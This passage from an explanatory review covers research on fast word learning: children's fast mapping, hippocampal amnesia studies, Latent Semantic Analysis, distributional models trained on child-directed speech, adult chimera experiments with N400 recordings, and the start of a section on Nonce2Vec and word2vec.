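Markson and Bloom used their game to test whether fast mapping is special to language. Half of the participants heard, while measuring another of the odd objects, that it was "the thing my uncle gave to me". They remembered this about as well as "koba", with scores of 62% to 100% across ages and delays. The other half saw the experimenter put a sticker on an object and later had to show where the sticker belonged. Their memory of this faded, and after a month only the adults were above chance. Markson and Bloom concluded that children learn words with abilities they also use for some other kinds of learning, but not all.

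Waxman and Booth disagreed, based on a study of 48 four-year-olds. After a week, the children remembered a fact just as well as a word. Over 90% of those who had learned the word also applied it to similar objects, but children did not extend the fact that an uncle had given the object. The difference may be due more to the choice of fact than to how the mind treats words and facts, because an uncle's gift is one particular object. Holland tested a fact that could be true of a whole kind of thing, "it comes from a place called Modi", and children extended it as readily as a name.

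Holland's other experiments give less support to Markson and Bloom. In three of the four that tested memory for facts after a week, the children did poorly, and she could not convincingly explain why they did better in the fourth. Children may well learn facts and words in the same way, but they don't remember either as reliably as the koba study suggested. They may remember actions better. Riggs and colleagues reported in 2014 that children could still reproduce an action after a substantial delay following a single demonstration.

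Some animals can also choose by elimination. In 2004 Kaminski, Call and Fischer described Rico, a border collie who knew the names of about 200 objects. When they put a new object among familiar ones and asked for it by an unfamiliar name, Rico usually fetched it. Four weeks later he fetched the right object in three of six tests, from among four familiar objects and four he had never seen. Six tests are few, and Rico could have used the same shortcut as Jaswal and Markman's children by choosing the only object that was neither well known nor completely new.

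*Names for Things… and Actions and Events* (Levine et al., 2017) reports that another border collie, Chaser, learned to identify 1,022 objects by name over three years of training. Gorillas and orangutans have done worse on a faster test. *Fast mapping in hominids* (2025) describes an experiment in which humans, gorillas and orangutans heard a new sound paired with a new object. When they heard the sound again, only the humans looked longer at the right object, and only if the background behind the objects had stayed the same. The apes' failure to look longer is weak evidence that they learned nothing, and Rico and Chaser had far more practice with human speech.

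### The hippocampus and a disputed shortcut

Memory researchers also distinguish fast from slow learning, but their fast system does store what it learns. According to complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records new information, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually takes over long-term storage. Two systems are useful because a network that keeps many memories in the same connections will damage old ones if it changes a lot for each new item. The hippocampus can hold a new word while the neocortex adjusts in small steps.

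On this theory, people with severe damage to the hippocampus should be very bad at learning new names. Sharon, Moscovitch and Gilboa reported an exception in 2011. They taught the names of rare animals and fruits to four adults with amnesia caused by such damage. When the participants saw a picture with its name and tried to remember it, they did much worse than healthy people. In a second condition, modeled on children's fast mapping, they saw an unknown item beside a known one and answered a yes-or-no question that let them infer which one the name referred to. They were not told to memorize anything, but they recognized the names as well as healthy people did, both ten minutes and a week later. Two people with damage to the anterior temporal lobe, a part of the neocortex that matters for knowledge of meanings, did not benefit. Sharon and colleagues concluded that fast mapping can store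 new words directly in the neocortex.

Later studies have mostly failed to replicate this result. *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* (Cooper, Greve and Henson, 2018) reviews the attempts. Smith and colleagues tested seven people with hippocampal damage in a close copy of the experiment and found no benefit. Two studies by Warren and colleagues also found none, although they left out the question about the object's features. The only successful replication in patients came from the original research group and involved three people. Their advantage disappeared when they learned a second name for the same object five minutes later.

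Healthy adults usually remember names better when they deliberately try to learn them than through fast mapping. *No evidence that 'fast-mapping' benefits novel learning in healthy Older adults* (Greve, Cooper and Henson, 2014) compared 24 older and 24 younger people, and both groups did worse with fast mapping. The older group had a smaller hippocampus on average, and fast mapping did not make up for their poorer memory.

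Cooper, Greve and Henson (2019) report in *Response to commentaries on our review of Fast Mapping in adults* that most commentators shared their doubts about the evidence, but some still thought it was good. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* (2024) supports the skeptics, and adds that adults whose amnesia began in childhood did not benefit from fast mapping either. The question is more open for children, because the hippocampus is still developing rapidly while they learn their first words, and some researchers continue to treat fast mapping in childhood as a special form of learning.

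Cooper, Greve and Henson (2019), in *Investigating Fast Mapping Task Components*, also tested parts of the adult task by removing the known animal from the display, the question that required an inference, or both. Healthy adults remembered more names when either was missing, and the most when both were. The known animal seems to hinder adults much as extra familiar objects hindered the two-year-olds in Horst, Scott and Pollard's study.

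## Latent Semantic Analysis: word meanings learned from text alone

In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) made the first large claim that a distributional model explains how people build a vocabulary. Their model, Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), learned word meanings from an encyclopedia alone. They argued that it gained vocabulary about as fast as schoolchildren do from reading, and that most of what it learned about a word came from passages that did not contain that word.

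### More words than reading seems to teach

Landauer and Dumais collected estimates that an American seventh grader learns 10 to 15 new words a day. She is about 12, older than the children in the chromium and koba experiments. Schools directly teach at most about 100 words a year, and by that age a child already knows nearly all the words she hears in conversation, so most of the new ones must come from reading. But she reads for only about 21 minutes a day, or some 50 short paragraphs. When researchers test children before and after reading, about one word moves from wrong to right for every 20 paragraphs, so she would learn only 2.5 words a day. Passages written specially to convey new words did little better, with fifth graders learning a given word from one reading only 5% to 10% of the time.

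Landauer and Dumais call this gap Plato's problem, after Plato's question of how people can know more than their experience seems to have taught them. Plato's answer was that people are born with the knowledge, and linguists such as Noam Chomsky have said something similar about grammar. Researchers who study early word learning appeal to constraints such as mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each thing has only one name. Adults don't stick to this rule. When 100 people title the same recipe, they produce almost 30 different titles on average. Landauer and Dumais accepted that learners need some constraints, but doubted that anyone had shown the proposed ones to be sufficient. They thought the way to find out was to build a working model and give it as much language as a person gets.

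### From articles to 300 numbers

Like the simplest models, LSA starts from counts, but it counts how often a word appears in each passage instead of counting the word's neighbors. Landauer and Dumais took the opening of each of 30,473 articles in an encyclopedia for young students, about 150 words per article and 4.6 million words in all. They made a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each article, and each cell held the number of times the word occurred in that article's opening.

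They then replaced each count with a weight:

weight = ln(1 + count) / (entropy of the word)

Entropy measures how widely a word's occurrences are spread over the articles. If a word occurs once in each of n articles, its entropy is the logarithm of n, so a word that occurs once in each of 1,000 articles gets about a tenth of the weight of a word that occurs once in each of two. This weighting helps with the wampimuk sentence, where a raw count treats "hairy" and "the" alike.

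The formula fails for a word that occurs in only one article, because the word's entropy is zero. Landauer and Dumais left such words out of the table. They noted that one can make a vector for such a word afterwards by averaging the vectors of the words around it. The vector for "wampimuk" would then be the average of the vectors for "hairy", "sleeping", "tree" and the other words near it.

LSA then applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique of matrix algebra that rewrites the table as the product of three others. The first gives every word a position on a set of new dimensions, the second gives every article a position on the same dimensions, and the third holds one number per dimension, its singular value, which shows how much that dimension contributes. Multiplying the three full tables gives back the original exactly, but LSA keeps only the 300 or so dimensions with the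 largest singular values, which give the closest approximation possible with that many dimensions. A word's positions on these dimensions form its vector, and the cosine compares two vectors as before.

Fitting noisy measurements to the right number of dimensions discards information but makes them more accurate, because each measurement helps correct the others. Landauer and Dumais give the example of someone on a hill who estimates the distances between three houses as 5, 5 and 8 units. If the houses stand along one straight road, the two short distances must add up to the long one, so 4.5, 4.5 and 9 are better estimates.

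Their worked example uses the titles of nine technical reports, five about computer interfaces and four about the mathematics of graphs. The first five titles are below. "Human" and "user" never occur in the same title, but both occur with "interface", "computer", "system" and "EPS". The last two columns show the values after the table is reduced to two dimensions.

| Title | "human", count | "user", count | "human", reduced | "user", reduced |
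|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human machine interface for ABC computer applications | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| A survey of user opinion of computer system response time | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| The EPS user interface management system | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| System and human system engineering testing of EPS | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Relation of user perceived response time to error measurement | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

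Each reduced number is the sum of two products, one for each dimension. In the second title, "human" has positions 0.22 and −0.11 on the two dimensions, the title has 0.61 and 0.17, and the singular values are 3.34 and 2.54. The new entry is 0.22 × 3.34 × 0.61 − 0.11 × 2.54 × 0.17 = 0.40. In effect, the model estimates that "human" could well have occurred in this title. Over all nine titles, the correlation between the rows for "human" and "user" rises from −0.38 to 0.94, while the correlation between "human" and "minors", a term from graph theory, falls from −0.29 to −0.83. Landauer and Dumais chose an example that works neatly, but the same thing happens throughout the large table, where changing any one cell usually alters the vector of every word.

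### The synonym test

Landauer and Dumais tested LSA on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. The task was to pick which of four words was closest in meaning to a given word. LSA chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the given word's vector. It got 64.4% right, while a large sample of applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5%. Guessing would get 25% right on average.

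The model's score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, it was 52.5% with about 300 dimensions, 13% with two or three, and 16% with no reduction. So most of the model's performance came from the reduction, and little from the weighted counts. Landauer and Dumais found the best number by trying many on the same 80 questions, which slightly inflates the top score. But scores stayed between 45% and 53% over a fairly broad range around 300, so the peak is unlikely to be due to chance.

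### Learning from passages without the word

A good score doesn't show that LSA learns at a human rate, since nobody knows how much English the applicants had read. Landauer and Dumais therefore measured how the model's knowledge of a word grew with exposure. They replaced a test word with a nonce word in a chosen number of articles, so that the nonce word appeared an average of 2 to 22 times in natural text, and then put the nonce word into the synonym question. Separately, they varied the total text from 2,500 to 30,473 passages by adding passages that contained none of the test words.

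Both changes helped. They fitted the results with an equation for z, a measure of how far the right answer stands out from the wrong ones:

z = 0.128 × log(0.076 T) × log(31.91 S)

T is the number of passages the model has processed, and S is the number that contain the word. Because the two logarithms are multiplied, each exposure to a word raises the result more when the model has processed more text. The equation gives about the same result for a word that has occurred in two of 25,000 passages as for one that has occurred in 12 of 2,500.

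Next they simulated a seventh grader who had read the equivalent of 25,000 passages. If she has met a word twice and the next paragraph contains it, her chance of answering correctly rises by 2.9 percentage points. If the paragraph doesn't contain it, her chance rises by only 0.0007 percentage points. But a paragraph hardly ever contains any particular rare word, and nearly 12,000 words of this frequency might gain from it indirectly. Across these words, a 70-word paragraph adds about 0.01 words to her vocabulary through the words it contains and about 0.08 through the words it doesn't.

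Over the whole vocabulary, the direct gain was 0.05 words per paragraph and the indirect gain was 0.15. Reading fifty paragraphs a day would then add about 10 words, three quarters of them indirectly. Classroom studies had measured the same direct gain, one word per 20 paragraphs. On this account, those studies were accurate but tested only the words on the page, so they missed most of the learning.

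The "10 words" a child gains in a day are the sum of tiny improvements to tens of thousands of words, each of which becomes slightly more likely to pass a test, rather than ten words learned completely that day. This resembles extended mapping much more than fast mapping. A direct exposure to a rare word still improves knowledge of it about 4,000 times as much as one paragraph without it, but how much the learner gains from that exposure depends on everything else she has read. Landauer and Dumais illustrated this by comparing a novice on the second paragraph of her life with an expert who has read two million. After one encounter with a new word, the novice's chance of answering correctly rises by 0.14 and the expert's by 0.56. They warned against taking these figures as estimates for people, because the figures lie far outside the range of the data.

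The experiment shows directly that a word's vector improves with text that does not contain the word. The three-quarters figure is less secure. Landauer and Dumais estimated the gain from a single paragraph from the slope of the fitted curve, rather than measuring it, and summed it over the whole vocabulary, so a small error in the slope would change the total considerably. The table also keeps every count forever, whereas the three-year-olds in Vlach and Sandhofer's experiments forgot a good deal within a month.

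However, LSA had less language to learn from than a child does. Landauer and Dumais estimated that a typical seventh grader has read 3.8 million words and heard about 50 million, compared with the model's 4.6 million. The model also lacked other information that a child has, including speech, grammar and the sight of the things that words name.

### What the critics objected to, and the replies

Landauer and Dumais accepted that words must connect with the world somewhere, but thought the connections could be few. Text alone places "rabbit" near "dog", "furry" and "ears". They argued that if one added columns to the table for pictures with and without rabbits, a handful of pairings would be enough to link the word to the animal. This offers an explanation of fast mapping, in which one or two sightings are enough because the learner has already picked up most of the word's meaning from talk.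 The explanation fits schoolchildren better than two-year-olds, who have heard far less talk.

Glenberg and Robertson (2000) disagreed in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*. They adapted a thought experiment in which a traveler lands in a foreign country with only a dictionary in the local language. She looks up the first word on a sign, then the words in its definition, then the words in those definitions, and never learns what any of them means. They also noted that nobody had built the version with pictures, and that someone would first have to know which pictures contained rabbits. Their criticism is fair if the proposal is taken as a complete theory of reference. But Landauer and Dumais had conceded that LSA does not explain how people recognize objects, and the criticism does not refute their claim about needing only a few pairings.

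Glenberg and Robertson also argued that relations among words cannot, in principle, account for how people understand new situations. People easily see that it makes sense to shield your face from the wind with a newspaper but not with a matchbook. In their view, people do this by imagining what a body could do with each object. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) makes a similar criticism of later models, which it considers fairly good at capturing which words people find similar but too weakly connected to perception, action and what speakers want.

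Landauer (2003), in *On what Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA/LSI) does and doesn't do*, replied that text can carry perceptual facts. For example, both LSA and people can work out from language alone how colors relate to one another, as on a color wheel. Still, he thought that connecting the model to the real world might prove intractable in practice. In the chromium experiment, a model of this kind might learn that chromium is a color, and even which colors it resembles, yet have no way to choose a tray. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen call it the "distributional paradox" that models without any contact with the world capture so much about meaning. They tentatively suggest that languages have evolved to suit human minds, so patterns of word use already reflect how people think.

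The second objection was that LSA ignores word order. It represents a passage by the average of its words' vectors, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997), in *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?*, tested how much this matters by having LSA grade 94 student essays about the heart. LSA scored each essay using the grades of the ten most similar essays and the length of the essay's vector. Its scores correlated 0.77 with the average of two professional graders' scores, and the two graders' scores also correlated 0.77 with each other. LSA's scores predicted the students' results on a separate short-answer test slightly better than the graders' did (0.81 against 0.70).

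This shows that word order adds little when judging how much a student knows about one topic from some 250 words. Word order can matter more when a learner meets a new word in a single sentence. The children in Roger Brown's experiment relied on the difference between "a seb", "some seb" and "sebbing", and those who learned that chromium was a color probably did so because it stood where "red" could stand. Averaging over the sentence loses almost all of this information. Landauer cited a conjecture that ignoring word order loses about 20% of the information, but the loss may be much larger for a single exposure.

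The third objection is that singular value decomposition needs the whole table at once, while a person learns one sentence after another. Landauer and Dumais answered that they did not suppose the brain performs this calculation, only something with a similar effect. They sketched a process in which each encounter moves a word a little closer to the words around it, and the change spreads through the words already learned until their positions settle. They did not build it, and in 2003 Landauer still listed the problem as open. He noted that the order in which people meet words affects what they understand, and compared the growth of their knowledge to that of a crystal. This objection is the most awkward of the three when the model is applied to fast mapping, because it has to be recalculated to take in a new word and so has no step that corresponds to hearing it.

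### Models trained on speech to children

Encyclopedia text is a poor substitute for the speech a toddler hears, and researchers had begun to use child-directed speech a few years before Landauer and Dumais published their simulation. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe a 1993 study by Redington, Chater and Finch, who took 2.1 million words from the CHILDES archive of recorded conversations. For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, they counted how often each of the 150 most frequent words appeared one or two places before or after it. Counting the four positions separately gave each of the 1,000 words a vector of 600 numbers. Unlike LSA, this method keeps some information about word order.

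Words with similar vectors formed groups that closely matched nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The model could also sort new words into nouns and verbs better than chance. In 1998 Redington and Chater reported that some words within these groups also clustered by meaning, such as a set of foods that included "playdough", but many clusters had no shared meaning. A few million words of ordinary speech to children therefore contain plenty of information about a word's part of speech, but less consistent information about its meaning.

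Huebner and Willits (2018), in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, obtained clearer word meanings with a larger sample and newer methods. They used five million words of speech to children up to three years old to train two recurrent neural networks, which process text word by word while keeping a trace of earlier words, to predict the next word. Although the networks were given no category labels, their representations of words fell into categories, with narrower ones inside broader ones. Skip-gram, a version of word2vec, scored about as well as the better network, but it tended to group words by theme ("dog" and "leash") more than by kind ("dog" and "cat"). Huebner and Willits also doubted that children could learn as skip-gram does, because it needs each word's frequency in the corpus before training starts.

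These results show what a learner could extract from speech to children. To test whether children use this information, researchers have asked whether a model's vectors predict the age at which children learn each word, and the findings conflict. Hills and colleagues found in 2010 that children learned words earlier if those words occurred alongside many different others. In 2022, Chang and Bergen used an equivalent measure with data from five languages and found that children learned such words later.

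Alhama, Rowland and Kidd (2023) tried to settle this question in *How does linguistic context influence word learning?*, using count-based vectors and skip-gram, both trained on child-directed speech. They linked words with similar enough vectors into networks and compared these with records of when children learn nouns and verbs. Words that shared contexts with many others were harder to learn. The models matched the children's learning best when context included only very nearby words, especially for nouns. Alhama and colleagues think much of the earlier disagreement came from different ways of measuring how varied a word's contexts are.

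Neither finding directly contradicts LSA, because LSA describes how older children get better at synonyms, and a word with many near neighbors may at first be hard to tell apart from them. But LSA treats everything in a 150-word passage as context, which is how a paragraph about one subject can improve LSA's representations of words the paragraph does not contain. If toddlers learn mainly from the few words on either side of a new word, they probably get much less of this indirect help, and Landauer and Dumais's three-quarters estimate may not apply to children of the age tested in most fast mapping experiments.

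## What adults and a distributional model learn from a few sentences

The children in the earlier experiments always had something to look at, such as a tray or a plastic gadget, so a model that learns only from text could not take the same tests. Adults who meet a new word in print are a fairer comparison. Like a model already trained on a large corpus, they cannot see the thing the word names but know nearly all the surrounding words. Researchers can also ask both for a rough idea of the meaning. The match is not exact, because adults have direct experience of things like bread, while the model has only processed sentences about them.

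In *Multimodal word meaning induction from minimal exposure to natural text*, Lazaridou, Marelli and Baroni (2017) gave adults very short passages containing a new word and tested what the adults thought it meant. They then tested a distributional model on the same tasks.

### Two real concepts behind one new word

If an experimenter replaces "computer" with a nonce word, a reader can succeed by guessing the missing word. Lazaridou and colleagues avoided this by inventing 33 concepts, called chimeras, each a blend of two real and somewhat similar things, such as a buffalo and an elephant. For each chimera, they took sentences containing either real word from a large corpus and replaced that word with the same nonce word. Each passage had two, four or six sentences. The sentences were chosen at random, so some gave few clues to the meaning.

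Herbelot and Baroni (2017) reused the data in *High-risk learning*, which reports 330 passages of each length and an average of 143 raters per chimera. The raters judged how similar the new concept was to each of six other concepts, called probes. Lazaridou and colleagues also used pictures to test what people thought the new things looked like.

One of the nonce words is "valtuor", a blend of cucumber and celery. In one of its two sentences, valtuor goes into a wholemeal sandwich with canned sardines. The other is a fragment that mentions it alongside low-fat dairy products, heart disease and a diet rich in olive oil. The average ratings were:

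| Probe | Similarity to valtuor |
|---|---|
| rhubarb | 3.00 |
| onion | 2.86 |
| strawberry | 2.14 |
| cushion | 1.71 |
| pear | 1.43 |
| limousine | 1.29 |

Neither sentence mentions a color, a shape or the word "vegetable", but readers gave rhubarb and onion the highest ratings, presumably because they know what people put in sandwiches. The ratings are noisy, though. Every average is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people rated this passage. If so, the cushion's total rating was two points higher than the pear's.

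### Adding up the context

The model needs no training on the new word. It adds the vectors of the other words in the passage and uses the sum as the vector for "valtuor". Landauer and Dumais had suggested nearly the same method for words that occur only once, but they averaged the vectors. The cosine is the same because a sum and an average point in the same direction.

Here is how it works with invented numbers. Real vectors have hundreds of positions with no such tidy labels.

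| | Food | Health | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| sardines | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| bread | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| diet | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| disease | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **valtuor, first sentence only** | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| **valtuor, both sentences** | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| onion | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| limousine | 0 | 0 | 5 |

After the sandwich sentence, "valtuor" has a cosine of 0.99 with "onion" and 0.11 with "limousine". The second sentence lowers the cosine with "onion" to 0.88, because the model adds "disease" to the sum just as it adds "bread". A reader understands that heart disease is a topic of the conversation, not a property of valtuor. The sum cannot represent this distinction, but in this example it still places "valtuor" much nearer to "onion" than to "limousine".

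The vectors that Lazaridou and colleagues added up came from images as well as text. *Combining Language and Vision with a Multimodal Skip-gram Model* (Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni, 2015) describes one way to build such vectors. The model learns to predict the neighbors of each word, as word2vec does, and for some words it also learns to predict the visual features of photographs of what the word names. The sum of several such vectors can therefore carry some information about what a new thing looks like.

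### How close the model comes to people

To score a model on one passage, researchers rank the six probes by their cosine with the new word's vector and compare this order with the order of the human ratings. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for six probes is

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 35

where d is the difference between a probe's two ranks. A score of 1 means the same order, and random orders average 0. Suppose a model ranks the probes for "valtuor" as onion, rhubarb, pear, strawberry, cushion, limousine. This looks entirely sensible, but the squared differences add up to 8 and the score is 0.77. Half of the loss comes from the pear, which people had placed below the cushion. With so few raters per passage, even a very good model could not get close to 1.

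Herbelot and Baroni rebuilt the additive model with vectors from text alone, which they had trained on 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia. They left out function words such as "and" and "of". For comparison, they also let word2vec continue its ordinary training on the passage. The average scores on 110 test passages of each length were:

| | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
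| Adding up the context words | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary word2vec training | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Scores for random orderings of six probes have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so an average over 110 passages is uncertain by roughly 0.04. Addition clearly does better than ordinary training after two sentences. The improvement from two sentences to six is less certain and depends on leaving out function words. *Attentive Mimicking* (2019) reports scores of 0.36, 0.37 and 0.36 when they are included, which is no improvement. Nonce2Vec, a more elaborate system that Herbelot and Baroni built to learn from very little text, did not beat addition on these passages.

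Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that adults learn very efficiently from small amounts of distributional evidence, and that their model behaved remarkably like humans. They considered distributional models a "convincing computational account" of word learning, even when a learner meets a word for the first time.

The chimera results support this conclusion for the first guess. A procedure that ignores grammar and does no new training scores well above chance from two random sentences. Wang and colleagues' observation that models need hundreds of instances of a word is therefore true of ordinary training, but a model that already has good vectors for other words can make a passable guess from one or two sentences.

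However, the model builds the new word's vector entirely from its background space, the vectors of the words it already knows. Herbelot and Baroni trained their vectors on 1.6 billion words, about 30 times as many as Landauer and Dumais estimated a seventh grader had read and heard. So the chimera study answers the objection about the number of exposures for the new word, but not for the thousands of words around it.

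The probes also make the test fairly easy. Herbelot and Baroni describe them as randomly selected, so a model can score well by getting the general topic right. A learner who knew only that valtuor was food would put the limousine and the cushion last without knowing whether valtuor was more like celery or bread.

Herbelot and Baroni were also concerned that addition and ordinary training are different procedures. A model that uses both needs a rule for when to switch, and it is unclear how often a word must occur before it stops being rare. They would prefer a single procedure for any amount of text. This matters for engineering, but it may not count against the model as an account of people, because McMurray and colleagues also proposed two processes for children, a quick choice in the moment and slow storage. Addition resembles the quick choice, since the sum is available at once and changes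 none of the stored vectors.

### Whether people use co-occurrence at all

A model's ratings can match people's even if the two arrive at them differently. The adults in the chimera study could have pictured the sandwich and reasoned about what might go in it. *The role of word-word co-occurrence in word meaning learning* (Fourtassi and Dupoux, 2016) removed this possibility by using a made-up language with no grammar and almost no content.

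Adults first learned four nonce words from pictures, two for animals (a deer and a swan) and two for vehicles (a car and a motorcycle). They then heard three-word "sentences" in random order, without pictures. Each sentence contained both animal words or both vehicle words, plus a new word that always went with the same pair. Finally, they heard one of the new words and had to choose between a squirrel and a trolley, neither of which had been named.

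Of the 50 people who took part, Fourtassi and Dupoux analyzed the 48 who had learned the original four words. Before hearing the sentences, these participants chose correctly 50.5% of the time, about chance. After hearing eight sentences for each new word, they chose correctly 72.4% of the time, although nobody had told them that words in the same sentence tend to have related meanings. Another round of sentences did not help, and they scored 68.2%.

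The only clue in this task is which words occur together, which is also the only clue the additive model uses. If the model had vectors for the two animal words, their sum would lie among the vectors for animals. The result is good evidence that adults can learn this way, but not that they can do so from a single exposure, since they heard each new word eight times before the first test.

Knowing the other words seems to matter a good deal. Fourtassi and Dupoux describe a similar experiment by Ouyang, Boroditsky and Frank, who used sentences with a fixed word order. Participants succeeded only when most of the context words were familiar English words. Fourtassi and Dupoux suggest that people given a fixed order attend to word positions and miss which words occur together, and that familiar words leave them more memory to notice both.

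### Informative and vague sentences

Herbelot and Baroni suspected that models did worse on the chimeras than on encyclopedia definitions because random sentences often contain few clues to a word's meaning. Human readers have the same trouble. In *Getting the Gist is not Enough*, Borovsky, Elman and Kutas (2007) had 26 adults read sentences that ended in a real word or a nonce word. Some sentences left little doubt about the last word, as in "I just installed a new word processing program on my PRESE". Others were vague, like one about a seat next to the prese in a small classroom.

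Right after reading each sentence, participants judged whether short test sentences used the new word properly. Someone who has learned that a prese is a computer should accept "He moved the prese" and reject "He sipped the prese". Participants were right 82% of the time after informative sentences and 72% after vague ones, compared with 50% for guessing. When the original sentence ended in "computer" instead of "prese", the figures were 89% and 85%.

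The researchers also recorded the N400, a wave of electrical activity in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word. It is larger when the word is hard to fit into its context. If a reader knows what a prese is, the N400 should be larger at "sipped" than at "moved", because she already expects the sentence to be about the prese. Borovsky and colleagues found this difference for nonce words that readers had met in informative sentences, but not in vague ones.

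The judgments show that readers learned something from vague sentences, although the brain recordings suggest that they learned nothing. A reader who knows only that a prese can stand next to a seat can reject "He sipped the prese". The more successful children in the chromium study knew roughly this much about their word.

*Semantic integration of novel word meanings after a single exposure in context* (Borovsky, Elman and Kutas, 2010) tested whether a new word becomes linked to other words. The researchers recorded brain responses from 24 adults, who read, for example, that Peter was gaping at a centerfold and wanted to borrow his friend's "yerge". After 12 such items, they saw "yerge" followed by "magazine", "novel" or "accident", and pressed a button to show whether the second word was real English. A known word usually makes a related word easier to process, which reduces the N400. After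 informative sentences, "yerge" reduced the N400 to both "magazine" and "novel", although the result for "novel" was only just significant. New words from vague sentences had no measurable effect.

New words of either kind did not speed up people's button presses. This is weak evidence against learning, because the test was probably too insensitive to detect a new link. Even real words sped people up only when the same word appeared twice, as in "magazine" followed by "magazine".

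These experiments have some limits as models of ordinary reading. *The Role of Repeated Exposure to Multimodal Input in Incidental Acquisition* points out that people who answer questions about each new word may soon realize they are meant to learn the words, and that early effects of this kind may not last. The 2010 experiment covered a delay of only a few minutes. A yerge, unlike a valtuor, was also a familiar thing, so readers could succeed by working out that the word meant "magazine".

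*Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain* describes studies with the same kind of task in which younger readers, aged 8 to 14, needed at least three exposures before their brain responses showed that they had learned the words.

Marson, Loca and colleagues (2025), in *Context-based learning of linguistic chimeras*, combined the two lines of research by recording people's brain activity as they read in Italian about chimeras, which are blends of two concepts. Participants read two sentences about each chimera. For example, one sentence was originally about a tiger and the other about eagles, but the nonce word "molk" replaced both animals' names. A third sentence then used "molk" in a way that fitted (few animals fly as high as molks) or did not (a technician was asked to repair one). The N400 was larger when the word did not fit, so two ordinary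 sentences were enough for readers to form some expectation about a blended concept. However, readers only needed to know that molks are animals to notice that a technician would not repair one.

Marson and colleagues also tested which computational measures predicted the size of the N400, and found that two did. One was the similarity between the earlier and later sentences according to BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. The other was how improbable the nonce word was in its new position, given the earlier sentences. The similarity of word2vec vectors, which are the same in every sentence, distinguished the fitting sentences from the others but was not among the measures that predicted the N400. The additive model also uses fixed vectors, so it may match people's considered ratings better than their brain responses in the first half second.

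### One meeting in ordinary reading

Outside the laboratory, writers rarely choose sentences to make a rare word's meaning obvious, and readers rarely stop to answer questions about it. When Nagy, Herman and Anderson published *Learning words from context* in 1985, many researchers believed that schoolchildren learned much of their vocabulary from reading, but no experiment had clearly shown it. In *Learning Word Meanings From Context During Normal Reading*, Nagy, Anderson and Herman (1987) had 352 pupils in the third, fifth and seventh grades read passages from grade-level textbooks, then tested them six days later on difficult words from the passages. The gains were small but reliable at every grade and ability level.

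In 1999, Swanborn and de Glopper combined 20 experiments on ordinary reading and estimated that pupils learn about 15% of the unknown words they come across. Pupils may also learn little about each of those words. For Silverman's thesis, sixth graders read stories alone and took tests designed to detect partial knowledge. A single exposure produced measurable gains only in what the thesis calls word discrimination.

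The 15% and the 82% in the experiment with "prese" come from different kinds of test, so the gap between them does not mean that adults learn five times as well as children. Borovsky and colleagues chose sentences that made the meaning clear, tested people within seconds, and asked a question that people could get right half the time by guessing. Nagy and colleagues used sentences from textbooks and waited six days. Both results can be right, because a good sentence lets an adult infer a meaning immediately, but a reader of an ordinary text will not have learned most of the unfamiliar words in it.

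In *Incidental Learning and Long-Term Retention of New Word Meanings From Stories*, Hulme, Barsky and Rodd (2019) had adults read stories that gave familiar words new meanings. "Foam", for instance, meant a safe hidden inside a piece of furniture. Each new meaning appeared two, four, six or eight times. Readers remembered the meanings reasonably well after only two exposures, each further exposure helped by about the same amount, and they showed no significant forgetting after a week. But they already knew the word "foam" and had to learn only its new meaning, whereas a child who hears "koba" has to remember the sound as well.

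Borman and Lupyan, in *How many words is a picture (or a definition) worth?*, compared sentences with more direct ways of teaching words. They taught 58 adults nonce words for meanings such as "the empty space at the top of a container". Each participant read definitions, looked at four pictures per word, or read five sentences that used each word without defining it. Participants then had to match the words to new material of the other kinds. Those who had read sentences, for example, had to recognize the right picture. The sentence group was right 33% of the time, compared with 21% for definitions and 19% for pictures. These scores are not quite comparable, because Borman and Lupyan counted a word only if the participant had passed a test on it using the same kind of material she had studied. If the test for sentences was harder, it would have left only the best-learned words in that group.

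In a second experiment, 86 adults read ten natural sentences for each of three rare English words and then defined the words. Borman and Lupyan used a language model to measure how similar the readers' definitions were to dictionary definitions. The average similarity was 0.29, compared with 0.20 for people who had said they did not know the words and 0.37 for people who had said they did. By this measure, after ten sentences readers were about halfway between not knowing a word and knowing it.

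## Nonce2Vec: learning a word vector from one definition

Adding up the vectors of the surrounding words gives a distributional model a usable first guess about a new word, but the model learned the rest of its vocabulary through its ordinary training procedure. Herbelot and Baroni tried to make that procedure work from a single sentence. Their system, Nonce2Vec, is word2vec with more aggressive training settings and some safeguards.

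### How word2vec learns

Herbelot and Baroni modified skip-gram, the version of word2vec that learns by predicting the words around a given word. In skip-gram, every word has an input vector, used to predict its neighbors, and an output vector, used when the word is itself a possible neighbor (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*). After training, researchers normally keep only the input vectors.

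To judge whether "hormone" is likely to occur near "insulin", the program takes the dot product of the input vector for "insulin" and the output vector for "hormone". It then turns this score into a probability with the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and high scores become probabilities close to 1. Checking every word in the vocabulary at every step would take too long, so the program compares the real neighbor with a few randomly drawn words, called negative samples. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 negative samples for a small corpus and 2 to 5 for a large one.

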